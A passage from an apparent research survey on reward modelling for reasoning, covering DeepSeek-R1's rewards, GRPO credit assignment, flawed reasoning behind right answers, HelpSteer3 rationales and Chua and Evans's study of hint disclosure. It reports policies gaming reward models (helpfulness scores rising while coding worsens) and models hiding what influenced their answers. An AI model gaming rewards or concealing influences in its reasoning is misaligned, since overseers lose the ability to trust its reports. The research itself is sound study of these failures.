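| Original | 3 outings × 2 masks = 6 a day; 6 × 2 days = 12 | – | – | – |
| Reworded | 2 masks × 3 outings = 6 a day; 6 × 2 days = 12 | Same | Same | Same |
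| Contradictory | 3 outings × 2 masks = 5 a day; 6 × 2 days = 12 | Same | Lower | Lower |
| Misread | 2 outings × 3 masks = 6 a day; 6 × 2 days = 12 | Same | Same | Lower |

The reworded version is a control. If its score changed as much as the other versions' scores, the reward model would be reacting to any edit, or to a less familiar word order. The misread version is the most revealing because it has the same length, tone, arithmetic and answer as the original, so the mistake can be found only by comparing the solution with the question.

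The test would take little compute, since it needs no new training. With 1,000 problems, the share of pairs in which the sound version scores higher would have a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, small enough to detect a preference of 55%. Writing the pairs would be harder, because changing one step changes the answer in most problems. The flawed version then needs either a second mistake that cancels the first or an unexplained return to the right number.

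No published study appears to have run this full test on a preference reward model trained on human ratings, but several come close. *EST-PRM* (2026) had a language model insert one error near the middle of a solution while preserving its style and tone. It also told the model to carry the error through to a wrong final answer, so a lower score could be due to the answer. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) matched the lengths of right and wrong responses, but its annotators removed cases in which only the reasoning or only the answer was correct, which are the cases this test needs.

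In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, researchers looked for flawed reasoning behind right answers. They built a reward model that scores solutions from 0 to 10 against a written rubric. Of the solutions it scored 0, 98.2% were right answers with flawed reasoning, compared with 17.6% of those it scored 10. A reward model can therefore detect many such solutions if it is designed to. However, this one followed a rubric rather than learning from raters' preferences, and the solutions weren't matched for length or tone.

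*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) compared pairs of correct solutions in which only one backtracked, or reconsidered an earlier step. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the rater, preferred the solutions without backtracking. These were also shorter, so the result could reflect a preference for brevity. Either way, a reward model trained on such labels could make a policy less likely to check its own work.

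The closest match is *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 103,000 pairs of reasoning traces, with both traces in each pair reaching the right answer, and trained a Bradley-Terry preference reward model on them. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled the pairs by judging whether individual steps were valid and concise and whether the reasoning as a whole was coherent and well organised. The researchers repeated each comparison with the order of the traces reversed and kept only consistent verdicts.

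On about 1,500 new pairs, the new reward model agreed with these labels 88.6% of the time. Since the answers were all correct, it must have learned to score something in the reasoning. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which is fairly good at finding wrong steps, agreed only 46.3% of the time. This suggests many of the labels depended more on organisation and efficiency than on mistakes. The researchers didn't match the traces for length, so the new reward model may have learned partly to give shorter ones higher scores.

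Even so, its scores were useful for finding right answers, although it had never seen a wrong one in training. When it chose among 16 attempts by Qwen3-8B at problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 64.0%. Zhang and colleagues also used it to train policies, multiplying a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one by

0.8 + 0.2 × σ(t)

where t is the reward model's score for the reasoning. A wrong answer still earns nothing, while a right answer earns between 0.8 and 1 depending on how it was reached. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 46.0% on five mathematics tests, compared with 44.0% when only the answer counted.

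## DeepSeek-R1: a reward that mostly does not read the reasoning

When Zhang and colleagues trained policies with their reasoning score, the quality of the reasoning could change the reward for a right answer by at most a fifth. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, gave reasoning quality no weight on mathematics, programming and logic. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes five rewards and the text each one scored.

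### Five rewards

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with two rewards that a program can calculate. For mathematics, the accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming, it depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. The format reward encourages the model to put its reasoning between special tags.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. If the target is English and 180 of 200 words are in English, the reward is 0.9, whatever the words mean. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, language mixing grew steadily worse without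 this reward, which kept the language consistent when it was used. The reward barely changed mathematics results but slightly lowered programming results. DeepSeek accepted that loss because people prefer readable reasoning.

The other two rewards come from reward models, which DeepSeek used for general requests such as writing and factual questions.

| Reward | Source of the labels | Text scored |
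|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reference answers and program tests | Final answer or code |
| Format | A rule | Tags around the reasoning |
| Language consistency | A word count | Reasoning |
| Helpfulness | DeepSeek-V3's preferences | Final summary |
| Safety | Responses marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines | Reasoning and summary |

The helpfulness preferences came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people. DeepSeek prompted it to write its own answer to a request, then compare two responses for correctness, helpfulness, relevance and concision. It judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order. DeepSeek averaged the judgments, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. The resulting 66,000 pairs included no reasoning questions. During R1's training, the helpfulness model scored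 only the summary that follows the reasoning, partly to limit interference with the reasoning.

The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with labelled responses. It scored the whole output because harmful content can appear in the reasoning even when the summary is harmless. It was the only reward model that scored R1's reasoning, and it was not trained to penalise arithmetic mistakes.

In R1's second round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used both reward models only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming-contest problems.

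People had more influence on R1's reasoning through examples than through rewards. Before the first round, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational, first-person style. A language model then rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek acknowledges that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model too much. Between the two rounds, DeepSeek also trained the model on about 600,000 reasoning samples. It kept only samples judged correct and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

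### How training changes reasoning that gets no score

Rewarding only the answer still changes the reasoning, because the training algorithm applies one result to the whole output. For each question, R1 wrote 16 outputs. The algorithm, called GRPO, compared each output's reward with the average for the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the output's reward and A is its advantage, which determines how strongly training makes the output more or less likely. If four of the 16 outputs are right, then leaving aside the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

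The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

ln P(output) = ln P(token 1) + ln P(token 2) + … + ln P(last token)

Training makes the output more likely by raising the terms in this sum, most of which belong to the reasoning. If one of the right outputs contains a false step, such as the mask problem's claim that there are two days in a day, that step gets the same advantage of +1.73 as the correct multiplication after it.

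These credits partly cancel out across many outputs. The table shows the total advantage of all the outputs that contain a given feature, using invented counts.

| Feature of the reasoning | Right outputs with it (of 4) | Wrong outputs with it (of 12) | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rechecks a calculation | 3 | 3 | +3.5 |
| Uses a stock phrase | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Misreads the question | 1 | 8 | −2.9 |
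| Guesses a rule from a few cases | 3 | 2 | +4.0 |

Training discourages misreading overall, even though it rewards the one output where misreading didn't lead to a wrong answer. It encourages rechecking, although nobody asked for it, but encourages guessing a rule slightly more, because the reward for each habit depends only on how often it accompanies a right answer.

Such changes appeared in R1-Zero. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training, although no reward was based on them. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum output length at about step 8,200, so the higher limit may have contributed to the later increase.

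Unscored reasoning can also become very short. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the reasoning of models trained on tasks without checkable answers shrank to about 10 tokens, including formatting, and never recovered. Longer reasoning may have coincided by chance with lower rewards early in training, but the paper does not fully explain the decline.

The same mechanism applies to R1's helpfulness reward. The reward model scored only the summary, but training applied the resulting advantage to the reasoning too. Leaving the reasoning out of the score prevents a reward model from rewarding particular steps directly, but the reward still influences the reasoning.

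### Right answers reached by flawed steps

R1 could earn the accuracy reward on some training questions by guessing. About 22,000 of the roughly 80,000 reasoning questions were multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, so a random choice would be correct between 12.5% and 25% of the time. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

Guo and colleagues found sound reasoning behind only about half of R1's and QwQ-32B's right answers, and the hardest problems don't explain this. Without the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the share was still only 56%. It was 53.8% for a preliminary contest in China and 57.7% for high-school olympiad problems from an online forum.

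Some flaws are much worse than others. Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws behind right answers from a small model trained only on answers:

| Flaw | Count |
|---|---|
| Skips a necessary check, such as whether x is zero before dividing by it | 34 |
| Gets the right number by coincidence, as in cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Infers a general rule from a few cases | 21 |
| Jumps to the right expression without deriving it | 21 |
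| Relies on an unproved assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| Makes an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

A teacher might forgive a missing check for zero but not the cancelled sixes. Both count as one flawed solution in a trace error rate, so two models with the same rate could differ greatly in how well they reason.

Mang and colleagues then tested four leading models from 2025 on 32 questions. They found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates would be misleading as estimates for ordinary problems, because the researchers chose questions on which their small model had used flawed reasoning for every right answer. But the results show that stronger models could also reach right answers to these questions through flawed reasoning.

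Checking answers can also penalise sound reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, which found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles, and both 1 million and 10 million are standard choices. A reward based on the reference answer would give 0 to a careful solution that assumed a different standard figure from the reference.

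### Whether rewarding answers improves the steps

Training on answers can still improve reasoning, because sound steps lead to right answers more often than flawed ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* turns this idea into a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the share of outputs with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives a right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. For a large group of outputs, the average advantages are:

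Sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

Flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 40% of outputs have sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 20% for flawed reasoning. The average reward is 0.48 and σ is about 0.5. Sound reasoning then has an average advantage of +0.84 and flawed reasoning −0.56, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

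The theorem requires α to be greater than β. The paper acknowledges that this may not always hold, because earlier training can leave a model with bad habits that happen to produce right answers.

The result also applies only to the average flawed solution, and some shortcuts do much better. In the same example, a shortcut that gives the right answer 80% of the time would have an advantage of (0.80 − 0.48) / 0.5 = +0.64, so training would reinforce it. If the average reward later rose to 0.9, the shortcut's advantage would become −0.33 and training would start to remove it. But once every output in a group has the right answer, all the advantages are 0, and answer rewards can no longer favour sound solutions over lucky ones.

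The paper's measurements fit this account. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on right answers and had a smaller language model judge its reasoning. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training onward. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

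They also compared a published model trained in this way with its untrained base model, giving each up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. With that many attempts, a model can easily get the right answer by luck. If 1% of attempts reach it by chance, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will. The base model caught up as the number of attempts grew when only the answer had to be right, but the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems when the reasoning also had to be sound. The base model couldn't have memorised the 2025 problems, because they came out after its training data ended. The benefit was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on a set with many physics problems.

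The rising share of sound reasoning conflicts with Ding and colleagues' finding that about 30% of right answers stayed flawed throughout training. Both studies used language models to judge the steps, so some of the apparent improvement could come from flaws becoming harder to detect. However, the researchers ran the judge several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts on hard problems themselves.

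Whether the model needs written reasoning to solve a task seems to matter a great deal. Yu and colleagues measured how much answers depended on the reasoning, and also tested whether the reasoning contained enough information to work out the answer. They deleted the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning, then asked GPT-4o-mini to infer it, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini's two answers matched.

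Training on answers lowered this measure on 17 of 40 tasks. It reliably rose only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the reasoning ended up both insufficient and unimportant to the answer, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. Rewarding answers apparently improves the reasoning when a model needs it to get the answer, and may let it get worse when the model doesn't.

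### Admitting the influence of a hint

Chua and Evans instead studied whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. Whenever a cue in a multiple-choice question made a model switch to the suggested option, another language model judged whether the response explicitly said that the cue had affected the first model's choice.

When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, R1 described the opinion's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model. R1's rate was much lower for every other cue.

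| Cue | R1 admitted its influence | DeepSeek-V3 admitted its influence |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59% | 7% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% | 0% |
| An earlier example with the wrong answer | 25% | 0% |
| Black squares beside the suggested options | 25% | 1% |
| White squares beside the suggested options | 22% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 6% | 0% |
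| A user asking "Are you sure?" | 0% | 0% |

R1 also reported influence that wasn't there. When it said that the professor had changed its answer, this was true 63% of the time.

Chua and Evans suspect that reward models taught older chatbots to hide such influences. They suggest that R1 avoided this pressure. Its main rewards depended on correct answers, so admitting an influence did not lower them. Writing down every relevant consideration may even have helped R1 weigh the evidence and answer correctly.

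But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards, because R1 also learned from edited examples of reasoning and its responses to the professor questions were typically twice as long as DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek had also trained a Llama model to imitate R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning for reasoning. That model's responses mentioned the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the ordinary version's almost never did. Training on examples alone can therefore teach a model to mention such influence, though this doesn't show what first led R1 to do so.

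### GPT-4o in place of a reward model

To test their explanation, Chua and Evans sampled each reasoning model ten times per question and looked for pairs of responses that gave the same answer, where only one mentioned the cue's influence. They then had GPT-4o score both responses for how well they followed instructions. Overall, the response that left out the influence scored higher in 63% of Gemini's pairs and 71% of Qwen's, with DeepSeek-R1 within that range.

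The win rates for individual cues are higher, with wide margins of error:

| Model that wrote the responses | Professor | Black squares | Argument | Wrong example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% (±17) | 86% (±19) | 65% (±20) | 78% (±15) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Qwen) | 84% (±10) | 95% (±9) | 85% (±12) | 100% (±0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% (±17) | No pairs | 78% (±29) | 80% (±39) |

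The overall rates for Gemini and Qwen are lower than their rates for any single cue, so the overall rates can't be simple averages of the same results. Both sets of figures support the same conclusion.

Chua and Evans give two reasons why a reward model might prefer the response that hides the influence. It scores a finished response without any record that the model switched its answer, so it could score a true admission as if it were made up. People may also prefer a simple explanation to one that backtracks and sounds confused, in which case a reward model trained on their choices would learn the same preference. Length could have a similar effect. Always choosing the shorter response would have favoured hiding the influence 69% of the time for Gemini, 73% for DeepSeek and 82% for Qwen.

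The scoring instructions explain part of the result. Some prompts told the model not to be biased by the argument or the wrong example, so a response that admitted the influence showed that the model had broken an instruction. A scorer that rewards following instructions should give that response a lower score. But the prompts with the professor's opinion and the black squares contained no such instruction, and GPT-4o still favored the responses that hid the influence.

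The larger limitation is that the experiment used GPT-4o in place of a reward model trained on human ratings. Chua and Evans cite earlier evidence that language models used as judges match human preferences well, but people might rate these particular pairs differently, and some might value the candour. The experiment makes it plausible that ordinary reward models discourage admissions, but showing the pairs to human raters would be a much better test.

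### Whether to score the reasoning

The best argument for scoring reasoning is that it can remove flaws that checking only the final answer rewards. Mang and colleagues trained one model on right answers and another on scores from their rubric reward model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and supplied the scores used to train that reward model, so this wasn't a test of human ratings either.

With the rubric reward, unexplained jumps to the right answer fell from 175 to 50, and skipped checks from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one solution judged both right and sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini also judged these solutions. According to a manual check, it didn't favour the rubric-trained model, but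 both the reward and the test would have missed any flaw that Gemini consistently overlooks.

A badly designed reward can make the reasoning worse. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small Qwen model on school arithmetic. Their step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. They checked the model's reasoning on 45 problems for contradictions and unsupported jumps.

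| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% |

The paper's abstract says the step-only reward produced more valid reasoning, but these results show the opposite. The model trained with that reward often repeated steps or contradicted itself, presumably because matching individual calculations was rewarded even when the whole solution made no sense. Adding a small reward for the answer seems to have largely fixed this. With only 45 problems, the 20-point gap between the mixed reward and answers alone is suggestive at best, but the gap between the step-only reward's 22% and the mixed reward's 60% is too large to dismiss as chance.

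Such a policy has learned to write steps that score highly. With human raters, it might learn to write steps that sound careful or confident. Rewarding steps for how they look can also make the reasoning less informative about how the model reached its answer.

Yu and colleagues tried a reward that avoids judging style. They added credit when the answer depended on the reasoning and when another model could infer the answer from the reasoning. Both measures improved, and accuracy matched training on answers alone. But a wrong argument can pass both tests if the model depends on it and it clearly points to one answer, so this reward wouldn't replace checking whether the reasoning is sound.

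DeepSeek said in 2025 that it used no reward model, whether trained on outcomes or on steps, for reasoning tasks. The exceptions were the language reward and the safety model. It avoided reward models because the model being trained learns to exploit them during long training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. It also suspected that imposing human patterns of reasoning would stop a model from finding better ones.

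Research practice had changed little by February 2026, when *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* reported that most training on checked answers still gave the reasoning no direct supervision. According to the paper, this is because step labels are laborious to collect and a fixed reward model is hard to keep useful as the policy's reasoning changes. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the second problem, since a fixed scorer may undervalue valid reasoning unlike any in its training data.

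## HelpSteer3: asking raters to give their reasons

DeepSeek didn't need a reward model for mathematics because a program can check the answers. Developers still train reward models on people's choices for requests that no program can check, such as writing an advertisement or a short story. A choice doesn't record the rater's reason, so some developers also ask raters to write their reasons down.

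A rater's reasons are different from the reasoning in a response. The reasoning in the garbled solution to the mask problem goes from three outings a day to 12 masks. A rater might reject that solution for an error in its reasoning, such as counting two days in a day, or simply because the other solution is shorter. Generative reward models also write out reasons, often called a critique, before they choose between two responses, and those reasons can be poor even if the chosen response is sound.

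### How HelpSteer3 collects reasons

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data include two kinds of written reasons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five raters compared each pair of responses, marked which was better and by how much, and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet to check facts but couldn't use language models. For the second kind, described in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on each response, and other people then edited the responses to fix the problems.

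Raters were free to choose what to write about, unlike in PRM800K, where they labeled each step. About half of the short justifications contained words linked to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing". About half contained words linked to clarity, relevance or formatting, and 31% mentioned length or detail. On science and mathematics questions, 62% mentioned correctness.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argue in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that raters are more careful when they have to give reasons, and they cite NVIDIA's work in support. But NVIDIA's papers give other explanations for the quality of the data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected reasons to make an earlier dataset easier to interpret. Although the raters gave reasons, their agreement was only moderate at first, with a kappa of 0.489. Kappa rose to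 0.843 after the researchers dropped outlying ratings and tasks with wide disagreement, and to 0.878 after they also dropped ties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes its high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and the same kind of filtering.

Even though raters gave reasons, their choices also taught a reward model to favour length. A reward model trained on the English-language choices preferred a short correct response to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% when the incorrect one was longer. For a reward model trained on choices in other languages, the drop was much smaller, from 84.7% to 78.3%, although the English-language raters had written longer justifications. The two groups worked for different companies on different prompts, so this doesn't show that writing reasons does harm. To test whether it helps, researchers could ask only half of the raters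 for reasons and compare how many planted errors each half catches.

### Matching a model's reasons with people's

Wang and colleagues used the reasons raters gave in HelpSteer3 to test whether language models choose responses for the same reasons as people. They took 250 comparisons from each of four areas: general requests, programming, science and mathematics, and languages other than English. GPT-5 merged the raters' comments on each comparison and split them into single points. It kept specific criticisms that the text supported, and dropped general impressions and points on which the raters contradicted one another. The researchers kept only comparisons with three to seven points, and the average was 4.4. They checked 93 by hand and found that the points reflected the original comments.

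A model taking the test lists five reasons in order of importance and then chooses a response. Another language model scores how well each reason matches each human point, from 0 for no match or a vague one to 1 for a full match. Each reason can count towards only one point, so one broad complaint can't earn credit for several. The measure, called rationale consistency, is:

RC = (1/N) × Σ (S / n)

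For each of the N comparisons, n is the number of human points and S is the highest total score that any one-to-one pairing of the model's reasons with those points can reach. Suppose there are three human points. The model's first reason scores 1 against point 1 and 0.5 against point 2, while its second matches only point 1, with a score of 0.75. Pairing the first reason with point 1 gives a total of 1, because the second reason then has nothing left to match. Pairing the first reason with point 2 and the second with point 1 gives 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, so S is 1.25 and the comparison scores 1.25 / 3 ≈ 0.42.

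### An advertisement for Tips

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. The raters preferred response B. Their comments came to four points:

- Response A left out the name Tips.
- It used hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
- It went over 100 characters.
- Response B left out the idea of playing in advance.

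Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, also chose B. The reasons from o3-mini, the smaller model, were that B labelled its ads as under 100 characters, used emojis and separated the versions clearly. None of these matched a human point, so o3-mini scored 0 out of 4. The reasons from o3 included the missing name, the excessive length and B's omission. They left out only the objection to hashtags, so o3 scored 3 out of 4.

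The human raters' points are open to dispute, though. Response A's first ad has 95 characters without its hashtags and 119 with them, and the user didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words. A response written to a word limit would lose credit even though that reading is reasonable.

Wang and colleagues call right choices made for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can keep different goals of its own. The experiment gives no evidence of that. The simpler explanation is that o3-mini relied on surface features that happened to favour the better response.

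The researchers tested 19 leading models of the time, and the best scored about 0.4. Some models that chose equally well scored very differently on their reasons, with o3-mini almost 50% lower than o3. A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret, though, because a model that lists five reasons can't score above 5/7 ≈ 0.71 on a comparison with seven human points. People also notice different things, which *HelpSteer3* gives as a reason to collect feedback from several raters even when they agree on how helpful a response is. We would need to know how well one rater's reasons match another's to judge how far the models fall short.

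### Rewarding the choice and the reasons together

Wang and colleagues then trained generative reward models with a reward that multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. The second is the average precision of the reasons, which gives more credit for matches near the top of the list:

AP = (1/n) × Σ P(k)

Here n is again the number of human points. The sum covers each position k that holds a matching reason, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match.

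In the advertising example, o3-mini made the right choice but gave no matching reasons, so it would earn 1 × 0 = 0. If o3's three matching reasons came first in its list, it would earn 1 × (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. If they came third, fourth and fifth, it would earn 1 × (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 ≈ 0.36. Both models would earn 1 if the reward depended only on the choice.

A wrong choice earns 0 however good the reasons are. The researchers also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the model then made choices that conflicted with the reasons it had given. A smaller weakness of the combined reward is that a model could gain by listing more reasons, because extra reasons at the end of the list don't lower the reward if they don't match, and training set no limit on the number of reasons.

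The table shows rationale consistency before and after training. The creative-writing test used 207 comparisons by a different group of raters.

| Test | Before training | Trained on choices only | Trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Rewarding the model only for its choices made its reasons worse on both tests. Adding the reasons to the reward raised consistency by 12 points on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from learning what HelpSteer3's raters tend to mention.

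The combined reward also improved the models' choices. The larger reward model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 87.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 84.9% after choice-only training. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones, it scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7%. Most of the JudgeBench gain came from programming and knowledge questions. In mathematics, the larger model scored 82.1% on JudgeBench with either reward, and slightly lower on RM-Bench with the combined one (95.5%, compared with 95.9%). The smaller model improved in mathematics on both benchmarks. These tests count only whether the model picks the better response, so they can't show whether it would mark down a lucky guess.

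The researchers also used the larger reward models to train a policy and tested it on Arena Hard v2, where a language model judges the responses. With the combined reward, the policy scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for choice-only training. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts contain requirements, such as a strict word limit, that a reward model trained only on choices doesn't learn to check.

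The reasons also changed. After choice-only training, 62.0% of the reward model's reasons praised one response without comparing it with the other, up from 17.8% before training. The researchers take this increase as a sign that the model often picks a winner first and justifies it afterwards. With the combined reward, the figure was only 0.05%. That low figure is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5 had kept only criticisms when it prepared the human points, so simple praise could hardly ever earn a reward.

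### Problems with human reasons as a standard

People can also choose first and find reasons later. HelpSteer3's instructions make this easy, since the first sentence of each justification must state which response is better. In Wu's experiment with swapped choices, people wrote convincing justifications for responses they had rejected. A reward model trained to match such justifications would learn to reproduce them, regardless of what had led to the choice. Having the model list its reasons before choosing doesn't ensure that those reasons determine its choice, as the conflicting choices after reasons-only training show.

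Even an honest rater gives incomplete reasons when limited to 50 words. Suppose a rater rejects a proof because its third step is false and doesn't mention that the fifth is false too. A model that finds only the error in the fifth step gets no credit, even though its reason is as good as the rater's. If three hurried raters all complain about the layout and miss both errors, a model gets no credit for finding the errors but scores well for complaining about the layout.

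The matching depends on a language model. Wang and colleagues found that two models gave almost identical consistency scores (R² = 0.983), but both could make the same mistakes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared language models' verdicts with human labels on 49 critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it judged a critique directly, and 92% when it compared the critique's main arguments with a human's. For the much cheaper GPT-4o mini, the figures were 27% and 73%. Having a human's reasons for comparison clearly helps, although 49 critiques are too few for precise estimates.

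Training a model to match raters' reasons also preserves any biases in those reasons. HelpSteer3's raters had instructions to slightly prefer the shorter response when two seemed tied, so some will have given brevity as a reason. Rewarding a model for giving the same reason makes the bias easier to see but doesn't remove it. The filter for specific criticisms should exclude remarks such as "sounds more professional", but it would let through a precise complaint about formatting.

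### Whether a reward model's reasons affect the policy

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that were about equally accurate but produced very different policies when used for training. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, RRM-32B picked the better response 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%. When they picked correctly, RRM-32B's reasons failed to match the reference reasons 59% of the time, and Qwen3-14B's 40%. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward kept rising.

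This fits the idea that poor reasons lead to a reward that a policy can exploit, but two reward models can differ in many other ways. The standard for good reasons is also uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro merged the human reasons for HelpSteer3, wrote the reference reasons for two other datasets, and then judged the matches. When Gemini 3 Pro took the test, it had the lowest mismatch rate of any model, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, perhaps partly because it had prepared the reference reasons and judged its own answers against them.

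Lai and colleagues also trained reward models with and without a check on their reasons. Choice-only training raised the mismatch rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 40.0% to 46.9%, much as in the Qwen team's experiment, but slightly lowered the rate of an 8-billion-parameter model, from 45.8% to 44.6%. So rewarding only choices doesn't always make the reasons worse. Requiring good reasons as well lowered the rates to 29.2% for the larger model and 34.6% for the smaller one.

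### Copying reasons or checking against them

A reward model can be trained to imitate raters' written reasons, but in *HelpSteer2-Preference* this lowered the score. A model trained to write the raters' reasons and then choose scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while the same model trained to give only the choice scored 90.0%. The researchers suspect that the model learned why one response was better more effectively on its own than by following human explanations. They had only about 6,600 comparisons, and more data or more structured reasons might change the result.

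Using human reasons to check the model's own reasons looks more promising, but the evidence is mixed. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran the Qwen team's method on two smaller models. Averaged over seven tests, the method scored 65.9% and 66.6%, while choice-only training scored 65.9% and 67.4%. The method was at a disadvantage because it could use only the 12,000 examples with human reasons, while choice-only training used 60,000. Matching choice-only training on one model with a fifth of the data is respectable, but the reasons have to be worth their extra cost.

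Li and colleagues propose a way to spread a few human reasons over more data. One model learns from them to write a checklist of points that a good critique should cover, including for comparisons without human reasons. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the critique's score is:

F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With two of four points matched, the score is 4/6 ≈ 0.67 if the critique misses the other two, but 4/8 = 0.5 if it gets them wrong. Rationale consistency, by contrast, gives 0 to a missing point and a contradicted one alike.

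The reward models trained this way averaged 69.2% and 70.3% on the seven tests. In further runs with a fixed total number of comparisons, performance improved as the number of human-explained examples rose from zero to 12,000. Li and colleagues also used the resulting reward models to train policies for 100 steps. Before this training, the policy scored 84.8% on a test of following precise instructions. Training with their reward model raised the score to 87.1%, while training with the choice-only reward model lowered it to 83.7%.

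### Reconstructing reasons that nobody recorded

Most datasets contain no reasons. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) try to reconstruct them for ratings of subjective qualities, such as how engaging a short story is. A reasoning model rates each story several times, writing out its thinking, and the researchers keep a version that ends in the same rating as the human's. Training on these explanations made language models agree more closely with human ratings. The researchers also used the explanations to help rewrite vague rating instructions, which raised agreement between different companies' models.

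The method selects explanations by their final rating, so it has the same weakness as selecting solutions by their final answer. A model guessing at random on a five-point scale has an 89% chance of matching the human rating at least once in ten attempts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a matching rating doesn't guarantee matching reasoning, and they present the explanations as a useful substitute for the rater's actual thoughts.

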